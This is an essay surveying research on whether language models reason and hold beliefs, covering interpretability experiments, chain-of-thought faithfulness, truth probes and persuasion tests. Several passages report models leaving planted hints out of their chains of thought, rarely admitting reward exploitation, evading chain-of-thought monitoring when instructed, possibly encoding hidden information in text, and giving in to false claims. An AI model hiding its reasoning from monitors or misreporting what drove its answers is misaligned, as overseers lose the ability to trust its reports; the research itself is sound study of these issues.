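How well people do on a reasoning problem depends partly on what it is about, which psychologists call a content effect. Many people accept the argument "All birds lay eggs; penguins lay eggs; so penguins are birds" because they know that the conclusion is true. The mistake is obvious when the same argument is made about crocodiles. If reasoning requires rules that apply to any content, one might expect a reasoner not to show such effects.

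The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task is a well-known example. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose the 4 or overlook the 7. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. They then check the beer drinker and the child.

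Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models in 2024. The models did better on syllogisms, Wason's task and other problems when logic and common knowledge pointed to the same answer. They were also less confident about the problems on which people took longer. These results weaken the argument that models can't be reasoning because familiar content sways them, since the same argument would rule out people. But they are not strong evidence that models reason as people do, because a model learns from text by people who make these mistakes and might reproduce the pattern without sharing its cause.

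Other researchers altered familiar puzzles. A standard trick question asks whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If someone changes the question to *two* kilograms of feathers, a system that relies on the familiar version may still say that they weigh the same. Millière and Buckner cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which small changes like this caused models to fail. They treat these failures as a continuing problem, but models have improved so much since then that the studies are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that a correct answer to a well-known puzzle is poor evidence of reasoning. A correct answer to an altered version is also poor evidence if that version has since been added to the model's training text.

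### Looking inside the network

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by examining what a network does between the question and the answer. They look for internal activity that carries a piece of information, change that activity, and see whether the output changes as it would if the network were using that information.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs such as "a = 7, b = 3, c = a, d = b, e = c". To find the value of e, the network has to trace e back to c, c to a, and a to 7, ignoring the lines about b and d. The chains were up to four steps long. Early in training, the network guessed among the numbers. Later it favoured values from the beginning of the program, a shortcut that often gave the right answer. Eventually it learned to follow the chains.

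According to Millière and Buckner, the trained network used its internal vectors as a kind of memory with addresses. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, passed the value along the chain regardless of the variables and numbers involved. Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of content-general computation. They leave open whether it is a bare inferential transition, because the vectors may lack the language-like structure and the mechanism may be less robust than a built-in rule.

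Training does not always produce one general procedure. Researchers trained another transformer, Othello-GPT, on moves from the board game Othello. It developed an internal map of the board, but later work suggested that it maintained this map with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict. Both networks were trained on a narrow task, so they show what transformers can learn, not necessarily what a model learns from ordinary text.

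Kim and colleagues studied language models directly in 2025, using syllogisms. An example with invented words is "All feps are wugs; all wugs are daxes; so all feps are…" Millière and Buckner report evidence of a circuit, a group of components working together, that completes such arguments whatever the words mean. Other parts of the model, which encode knowledge of the world, can override the circuit when the valid conclusion conflicts with the model's training text. This account resembles psychologists' explanation of content effects in people, in which a general rule competes with particular associations. If the account is right, a model can have a logical rule and still get the answer wrong.

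The Dallas question comes from a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered it. They found that activity representing Texas, which the question doesn't mention, contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step influenced the answer. They also found that the model used a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" at the same time. The researchers said that their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

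This is good evidence that the model reasoned in Buckner's minimal sense. It is also evidence that part of the process was content-general, because the step from a state to its capital still worked when the researchers substituted a different state. It doesn't show that the model combined two sentence-like premises by a rule of logic, or that anything in the model treated the fact that Dallas is in Texas as a reason for the answer.

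Millière and Buckner reach a similarly divided conclusion about models in general. They find the case for reasoning tenuous on accounts that require beliefs and endorsement, but they find increasingly suggestive evidence on less demanding accounts that models can reason in principle, "if not in practice". They therefore mainly doubt the second step of the argument from samples, the claim that all the samples of reasoning belong to one kind.

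### Models as Markov processes

Some sceptics think that a general description of language models makes this evidence unnecessary. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* relies on the fact that a model's next token depends only on the text in its context window, which has a maximum length L. If V is the set of tokens, the model assigns to each text x of up to L tokens a probability distribution over V:

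> κ(· | x)

This makes the model a Markov process of order L, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The present state includes everything in the context window, which could be a whole book. The paper concludes that apparent reasoning consists of statistical regularities in κ, not explicit logical mechanisms.

The description is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. An ordinary computer program could read two premises, apply a rule of logic and print the conclusion. If the program accepts texts only up to a certain length, it too assigns a distribution to each text, with probability 1 for the right conclusion. It is then a Markov process that contains an explicit logical mechanism. Block's machine could have the same κ and consist only of a table. So κ specifies what a system will print and how often, but not how the system arrives at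 it. No real model could store such a table, so it has to compute the distributions, and the dispute is about how it does that.

The paper considers a reply of this sort. It acknowledges that transformers are far more complex than simple Markov models, but argues that this shouldn't change our view of what they do, because a model is still optimising a loss function that yields the most likely next token. This is the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating the goal of training as a full account of the trained system. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but that doesn't fully describe what someone is doing when they work out the capital of Texas.

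A more modest claim in the paper survives. Nothing in the training objective guarantees that a model will be logically consistent, so researchers should measure how consistent it is. The paper proposes two measures. One compares the model's predictions before and after a change that ought not to matter logically, such as a change of wording. Suppose that a model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.95, "Dallas" 0.03 and everything else 0.02, and that after rewording the figures are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

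> ½ (0.15 + 0.12 + 0.03) = 0.15

A perfectly stable model would score 0.

The other measure requires that when y follows from x by some rule, the model gives y a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. As it stands, even a perfect logician would fail this test. "It is cold and wet" implies, by the same rule, both that it is cold and that it is wet, and the two continuations can't both have a probability above one half. Asking about one conclusion at a time would avoid the problem.

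The paper rejects the first step of the argument from samples, because it takes the meaning of "reasoning" from definitions such as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. It recommends that researchers say "inference" instead, as statisticians do when they generalise from a sample. But philosophers such as Boghossian use "inference" for the process in dispute, so changing the word would not end the argument. For further research, the paper proposes training small transformers on artificial data with a known logical structure to see what they learn, which is more promising. Wu and colleagues ran a very similar experiment, and their network learned to follow the chains.

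### An alien intelligence

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is sceptical for a different reason. In a conversation introduced by Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says AI does not think or reason as humans do, and describes it as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it, and wants them to adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain their thinking either.

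If "reasoning" refers to a specifically human mechanism, Mitchell's view implies that the third step of the argument from samples is false. If it refers to a broader kind, models could belong to that kind and still be alien, as an octopus might be. Her two claims are also in slight tension, because the worse our methods for studying machine cognition are, the less sure we can be that its mechanisms differ from ours in the ways that matter.

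One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it was responding to small, unintended movements that people made when it reached the right number. Nobody had been cheating, and testing the horse on more sums of the same sort would not have exposed the mistake.

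A similar precaution for the Dallas question is to use invented places. An experimenter might tell a model that Tovin is in the province of Marle and that the capital of Marle is Essey, and then ask for the capital of the province that contains Tovin. The model can't have memorised a link between Tovin and Essey. It could still answer correctly by repeating the last name in the stated facts, so the experimenter should also change the order of the facts and add irrelevant provinces.

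## Whether the written chain of thought is the reasoning

Before answering the question about Tovin, many current models would write that Tovin is in Marle, then that the capital of Marle is Essey. If these lines are the model's reasoning, anyone can check whether it reasoned by reading them, without tracing activity inside the network.

People who call a chain of thought the model's reasoning could mean that writing the text helps the model reach its answer, that the text reports what led to the answer, or that the text is itself the reasoning. One of these claims can be true without the others. Humming may help someone solve a crossword faster, but it doesn't report how they solved it. The minutes of a meeting may accurately report how a committee reached its decision, although they didn't help it decide.

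### Why writing helps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually train models to write before answering. They give a model a problem with a checkable answer, and the model writes intermediate text followed by an answer. A program checks the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make texts that led to right answers more likely. This procedure typically doesn't score the intermediate text itself. When DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero, for example, a muddled text that ended in the right answer earned the same reward as a flawless one.

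The text can help because a network has a fixed number of layers, and can therefore perform only a limited number of successive operations before it must produce a token. Suppose a conjuror hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups 300 times. A model that reads the list of swaps and has to answer at once must work out their combined effect in a single pass through its layers. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to deal with one swap at a time, because it can read the previous position from its own text. For a network with L layers that writes n tokens, the longest possible chain of successive layer operations grows from L to about

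> n × L

A model with 100 layers that writes 2,000 tokens can perform 200,000 operations in sequence instead of 100. Millière and Buckner explain that a chain of thought therefore lets a model solve inherently serial problems that it could not solve in one pass.

A person multiplying 47 by 36 on paper might write 282 (47 × 6) and 1,410 (47 × 30), then add them to get 1,692. If someone secretly changes the 282 to 292 before she adds, she will get 1,702, which shows that she is using what she wrote. Millière and Buckner point out that a model does not necessarily use its written steps in this way.

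*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the chains of thought of Claude models, inserted mistakes or reworded them. The answers depended on the text considerably more in some tasks than in others. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a 2025 study of several models found that between 30% and 60% of their written steps had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Many steps therefore did have an effect, and a person's rough working also contains unnecessary lines.

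### The Apple puzzles

Researchers at Apple compared models with and without a long chain of thought in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One pair was DeepSeek's R1, which writes at length before answering, and V3, which does not. The researchers used puzzles they could make larger, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

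On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did at least as well as those that wrote a chain of thought. On medium-sized puzzles, the models that wrote a chain of thought did better, which is good evidence that the text helped. On the largest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The study presents this collapse as a fundamental limitation of the models, a claim that attracted most of the criticism.

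To move n disks, a player must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore

> M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves with ten disks and 32,767 with fifteen, but the same short rule produces all of them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) therefore objects that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. It also objects that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the scoring did not separate models that could not solve a puzzle from models that reached a limit on how much they could write. Its human author thanks the model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* argues more generally that individual failures cannot prove that models lack the ability to reason.

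These are good reasons not to conclude from the collapse that the models were not reasoning. A person who understands the rule might also make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Solving a maze with the wrong working

A text can help a model even if it is about a different problem. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. For working, they used records of a standard search algorithm called A*. At each step, A* examines the cell with the lowest value of

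> f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The record lists the cells in the order in which the algorithm considered them, so a program can check every line.

The researchers trained one network on 500,000 mazes paired only with their solutions. For a second, they added the correct record of an A* search through each maze before its solution. For a third, they shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. They then tested the networks on 1,000 new mazes of the same type and 1,000 cave-like mazes of a type absent from the training data.

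| What came before each solution in training | Solved, familiar type | Solved, cave-like type |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| The correct search record | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| The record for another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The network trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record for the maze it was solving, but it found a correct path in five out of six mazes. Evidently the text helped even though it did not describe a search of that maze.

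It is less clear how the text helped. Each extra token gives the network another pass to compute. If the network always wrote the same row of dots, it could do more work in parallel, but it could not use the dots to carry a result forward to the next pass. The details of a search record could carry such a result, in a form that no reader would recognise. For example, a model tracking the conjuror's ball could use the word "perhaps" to mean the third cup, if it did so consistently. *State over Tokens* (2025) recommends treating chains of thought as the stored state of a computation, not as English prose.

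When the network trained on correct records solved a maze of the familiar type, it wrote a valid record 97.7% of the time. In a separate experiment with mazes that required longer searches than any in training, the figure fell to about 52%. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave some networks further training that rewarded only correct solutions, much as developers do with commercial models. One network's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct solutions that had a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

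These networks were trained only on mazes, and a large model that has learned English from trillions of words may be more likely to use words in their ordinary sense. But the researchers got broadly similar results when they trained an existing language model with 8 billion parameters on the mazes, and their results are still a reason for caution about chains of thought that sound human. R1 sometimes writes "aha" partway through a problem, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of sudden insight. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, criticises such interpretations, along with the assumption that a longer text means more thinking. In the maze study, the length of a network's record closely matched the difficulty of the maze when the maze was of the type used in training, but not when it was of an unfamiliar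 type.

### Hints that the text leaves out

To test whether a chain of thought reports what led to an answer, researchers need independent evidence of what led to it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got this evidence by planting hints. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that favoured one option, such as a professor's opinion or what looked like a leaked answer key. If the model switched to that option, the hint was probably the reason, and they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

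Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

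The exact percentages are not very reliable. Young found a rate of 75% for R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same texts gave an overall rate of 83% instead of 70%. Some of the switches may also have been accidental. But it is hard to explain all the omissions this way, and in each genuine one, the text gives an argument for an answer but leaves out something that helped produce it.

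Such omissions also occur on questions without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a different argument each time. Models trained to write a chain of thought generally contradicted themselves less often, but still did so sometimes.

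The explanation a model gives the user after its chain of thought can be even less complete. In a rough count of keywords, Young found words related to the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. The count does not establish this, since a text can mention a professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason.

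### How people explain their own choices

People also leave out causes of their judgments. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described several examples in 1977. In one, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made any difference.

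Another of their experiments closely resembled a hint test. Students memorised pairs of words, and some students' lists included the pair "ocean" and "moon". When the experimenters later asked for the name of a detergent, these students were about twice as likely as the others to say "Tide". They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer why they made a choice, using general ideas about what influences such choices, much as an onlooker would.

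A model's failure to mention a hint shows that the text is an incomplete report. We would not conclude that the shoppers and students could not reason, and by the same standard, the omission does not show that the model can't reason, or even that it did no reasoning about the question.

The comparison is not exact, because the shoppers explained their choices after making them, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers. A closer human case is a pupil who glimpses the answer key and then writes a solution that reaches the right number. The pupil may have worked through some of the steps and altered others to fit the answer, and a teacher who saw only the page could not tell which steps were which.

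### Chains of thought in 2026

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what three leading companies had published about their models' chains of thought up to October 2026. In September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading the model's text. The model could also complete a considerably wider range of tasks without a chain of thought, and had considerably more control over what it wrote in one. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but still wrote legible and informative text. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful text, though less of it in more powerful models.

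OpenAI adds that its evidence comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that require less reasoning. This would make sense if hard problems still require more successive steps than the model can perform in a single pass.

The limit on how much a model can compute without writing anything down may be changing. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A looped network runs its input through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can perform longer chains of operations without writing them down. Someone reading its chain of thought would then see less of the computation, even if every word was accurate.

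Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a text can mislead, and each needs its own test. The text may justify an answer that the model had already settled on, which researchers can reveal by planting hints. It may give the model room for a computation that the text does not describe, which researchers can look for by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Or it may contain a code, which researchers can check for by rewording the text without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information that readers could not see.

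### A valid process

Since neither a right answer nor a plausible text guarantees that a model has reasoned, one proposal is to define reasoning by the process. Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define it as selecting rules and applying them, step by step, to existing beliefs and current evidence in order to update those beliefs in a principled way. At step t, the system has beliefs B, evidence E and a set of rules R. It obtains its next beliefs by choosing a rule r from R and applying it:

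> B(t+1) = r(B(t), E(t+1))

A step is valid if it applies one of the rules exactly. It is sound if its premises are also true.

Suppose that a system has to find out whether Beth, Carlos, Dana or Emil can chair a meeting on Thursday afternoon. Its beliefs are a list of possible chairs, and its rule is to remove anyone whom a new piece of evidence excludes. Beth is on leave, Carlos works only in the mornings, and Dana chaired last week and may not do so twice running. The system removes one name at each step and is left with Emil. If Beth's leave had in fact been cancelled, the process would still be valid but no longer sound. Another system might guess Emil and then write the same three lines. Lawrence and Maasch would call it a reasoning zombie, because it produces the output of reasoning without a valid process. (They are not referring to consciousness, which their definition does not require.)

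*What is AI reasoning?* (2026), a later presentation of the argument, stresses that a system can learn its rules from data, so a neural network could qualify. The paper leaves open whether any current model does.

The definition usefully directs attention to the mechanism, but it is both too strict and too loose. People skip steps and misapply rules, so if reasoning must be exact, many of the examples of human reasoning from which we learned the word would not count. Lawrence and Maasch say they make no claims about natural intelligence. In that case, they are proposing a useful standard for machines rather than identifying what those examples have in common.

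The definition is too loose because almost any program follows some rule exactly. Lawrence and Maasch give the example of a program that trivially meets their standard by answering "4" to every question. The system that guessed Emil also follows rules, those of the arithmetic inside its network. Anyone who denies that it reasoned has to specify that the relevant rules are about leave and working hours, then check whether the network follows them. Lawrence and Maasch do ask researchers to specify the rules for each problem, but their definition doesn't determine which rules matter.

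*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more practical test, checking the written steps, for instance by verifying the arithmetic or replaying the reported actions. A model that writes valid steps for many unfamiliar problems is unlikely to be guessing. But on a single problem, the test would not distinguish between the system that eliminated three colleagues and the one that guessed.

In Lawrence and Maasch's scheme, a system may also write a record of its steps, but this record is separate from the reasoning. This does not fit a chain of thought that the model reads as it goes along. When a model writes that the ball is under the third cup and uses this to work out where the ball is after the next swap, the text is its working memory, and so part of the reasoning. The rest of the reasoning happens in the network. If the next swap exchanges the third and fifth cups, the model writes "fifth",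 and the step from "third" to "fifth" takes place between one token and the next.

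## Whether a model believes what it asserts

A model asked to plan a weekend in the French capital may write in its chain of thought that the capital of France is Paris, and then suggest trains and hotels there. It will also answer "Paris" if the user asks what the capital is. But if the user argues for long enough that the capital is Lyon, the model may agree, and it is then hard to say whether it ever believed that the capital was Paris. If Boghossian and Smithies are right that reasoning is a change of belief, whether a model has beliefs also affects whether it can reason.

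A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France normally says so sincerely, acts on it, draws conclusions from it and still believes it next week. Because assertion, action, inference and stability usually occur together in humans, people can learn the word "belief" without deciding which of them it requires. But a spy asserts things she doesn't believe, and a man who believes that flying is safe may still refuse to board a plane. These features seem to separate more easily in models, and theories of belief disagree about whether a model has a belief when only some of them are present.

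### Three theories of belief

On one theory, a belief is a stored representation. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended. To believe that Paris is the capital of France is to have an internal state that means this and has the usual effects of a belief, such as leading someone who wants to see the capital to travel to Paris. Storing the information isn't enough, since an encyclopaedia does that. The model has the belief if its network contains a state that shapes both its answer and the travel plans it writes. When it says "Lyon", that state may still be there, in which case the model is asserting something it does not believe.

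The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats belief as a pattern of dispositions. Someone believes a thing if she fits, closely enough, the stereotype of a person who believes it, which covers what she tends to do, think and feel. In one of his examples, a professor argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but is always a little surprised when a Black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks that a plain yes or no about what she believes would be misleading. The model might be a similar case. It gives the right answer and plans the right trip, but it may feel no confidence, and a persistent user may talk it out of its answer. (Putnam thought that an animal could fit the stereotype of a tiger without being one. For Schwitzgebel, there is nothing more to believing than fitting the stereotype.)

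According to interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended in different forms, beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a recent definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Suppose a model says that Paris is the capital of France and chooses trains to Paris when a user asks for a weekend in the capital. We can predict both responses by supposing that it believes Paris is the capital. If it later says the capital is Lyon, an interpreter has to decide whether it has changed its mind or is only humouring the user. One way to find out is to ask it to plan another weekend in the capital and see which city it chooses.

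People more or less satisfy all three theories, so we can't tell from human examples which one is right. This is the qua problem again, but here each theory suggests its own experiments.

### Truth inside the network

To look for stored beliefs, researchers use probes. A probe is a small program, separate from the model, that takes in the network's internal activity as it processes a sentence and tries to tell from this alone whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. They give four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

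- Accuracy: what the probe reads should mostly be correct on subjects that the model ought to know about.
- Coherence: if the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
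- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it works out what to write.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can only test it on settled facts, and settled facts have other things in common. The probe might instead be detecting what most people in the West believe, or what is easy to check online. Requiring coherence as well doesn't rule out these alternatives, because they are also fairly coherent.

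An early probe meant to detect truth failed in a simpler way, on sentences containing a negation. Azaria and Mitchell had trained it only on sentences without one, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy fell this far even when they also trained the probe on some other negated sentences, so it had not been detecting truth.

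Later work suggests that the network did represent truth, but not in the way the probe assumed. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that truth takes up two dimensions of a network's activity. In their model, the activity a for a sentence is roughly

> a = μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average activity for sentences of that type, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vectors g and q are two directions in the network's activity. True and false affirmative sentences therefore differ along g + q, and true and false negated sentences along g − q. If a probe has learned the first direction, its success on negated sentences depends on

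> (g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

The probe can only guess if g and q are equally long, and it gets negated sentences systematically wrong if q is longer. Researchers can avoid this by training the probe on both affirmative and negated sentences, so that it learns g alone. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with statements about cities, translations from Spanish, and the negations of both. In 15 versions of a model, the probe then ranked a true statement above a false one 94% to 100% of the time.

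The results also depend on which layers researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes only on affirmative sentences. In layers 4 to 10, these probes gave almost every negated sentence the wrong truth label, but in the middle layers they handled negation well.

A network can represent the truth of a sentence and still answer wrongly. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, on negated statements about which country a city is in. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the scores behind OLMo 2's answers separated them by only 0.8 standard deviations, and Apertus tended to favour the false ones. The models may have answered according to whether the city and country belonged together, ignoring the "not". Further training on example answers corrected both models, while the probes did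 as well as before. The base models therefore met the accuracy condition on these sentences but largely failed the use condition, so they did not believe these truths if a belief has to guide what a system does.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes carried over between most kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth, but failed when a model was lying to please the user. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might represent truth in several separate ways. The model would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have to look for them subject by subject.

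*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one way a network trained to predict text could come to represent truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A page that places Paris in Spain is more likely than most to get the next capital wrong, so a network that detects the first mistake can predict the rest of the page better. A very small transformer trained on such text first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false. Inferring that a model cannot track truth because its training rewarded only prediction would therefore be the redescription fallacy. But if truth encodings arise this way, the probes might be detecting whether a page is reliable rather than whether a statement is true.

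### Paris or New York

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether such internal states guide answers. They told models, for example, that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital and let the model write out its reasoning. As it did so, they recorded the network's activity at many points. They copied each recording into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in a sentence beginning "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model went on to mention Paris or New York. A city's dominance is the share of recordings that led the model to mention it. The score is Paris's dominance minus New York's, and ranges from −1 to +1.

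When nobody had suggested a wrong answer, the median score over 300 questions of this kind was 0.45 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B. After a bare assertion of the wrong answer, it fell to −0.35 for Gemma and 0.21 for Llama. When the prompt attributed the wrong answer to a source, Gemma's score was −0.40 for the Encyclopaedia Britannica and −0.22 for an anonymous Reddit post.

To find out whether dominance affects the answer, the researchers strengthened the activity for the option the model had not chosen. In Gemma and Llama, this moved the model's relative support for the two options in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, on these questions and a second task about what pronouns refer to. In some cases the answer itself changed.

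This is good evidence that the model uses these states, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. The researchers define a belief as a representation of a concept that guides the response, and say that it need not be what the model holds to be true. But only a claim about Paris, not the concept of Paris, can be true or false. A novelist writing about a world in which New York is the capital of France keeps New York in mind without believing that it is the capital. A stricter test would also use a truth probe to check whether the model represents the *claim* about New York as true while it gives that answer.

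People can usually say what they believe, so the study also tested whether models could report these states. After seeing 30 examples, a model classified the dominance of an answer in its own network as low, medium or high. Gemma and Llama were right between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Each model was more accurate about its own states than about the other's, so they were not relying only on the wording of the questions. Still, people are usually right about their own beliefs more often than this.

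### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether belief is a useful idea for predicting what a model does, without examining the inside of the network. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

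For every case, the researchers asked 16 separate questions. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then supposed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. The chance of deciding "yes" is given by

> logit(chance of yes) = β [logit(z) − logit(t)]

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), t is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β measures how sharply it switches. Suppose that a model is 30% sure that a patient has the disease, and that t is 20%. If β is 2, it will order the test about 75% of the time. If β is 10, it will do so over 99% of the time.

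The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, they correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so the probabilities these models stated matched their decisions.

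More capable models were also less sensitive to wording. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not is worth taking when the chance of illness is above one in three. An instruction to test everyone whose risk is above one in three therefore calls for the same decisions. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, made nearly the same decisions with either wording.

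An interpretationist can take this as strong evidence that the best models have beliefs. A spreadsheet that compared each patient's calculated risk with a threshold would be just as consistent about kidneys, but it couldn't be applied to werewolves. When the researchers fitted their formula to two of the areas, it also predicted decisions in the third quite accurately. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all this and deny that it amounts to belief. Someone who thinks that beliefs are stored representations would still want to know what in the network corresponds to z.

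It is also unclear *what* has the belief. The researchers had two of the models reason about the same case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two conversations with the same model can produce different beliefs about the werewolf, although they will probably agree about Paris, which the model learned about in training. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by defining a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This is convenient for experiments, but it makes belief depend on assertion, which is only one of the things that occur together when a person believes something.

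### Giving way and covering up

Unlike Smolin and Wilder, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with the models they studied. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, they tried to persuade 16 models of five false claims: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landings were fake, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were successors from February 2026. They offered the models no evidence for the claims. In some conversations, the user said that he and the model were friends and that friends trust each other. In others, he argued that the model had only learned patterns from its training text, so it could not be certain of anything and had no right to reject his claim.

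Every model eventually gave way. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, often to the appeals to friendship. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and gave in only after longer philosophical arguments. The researchers point out that no model took the obvious option of admitting that it could not answer the argument but keeping its view anyway. People often do this. For example, most of us cannot say what is wrong with Zeno's proof that Achilles never catches the tortoise, but still believe he would.

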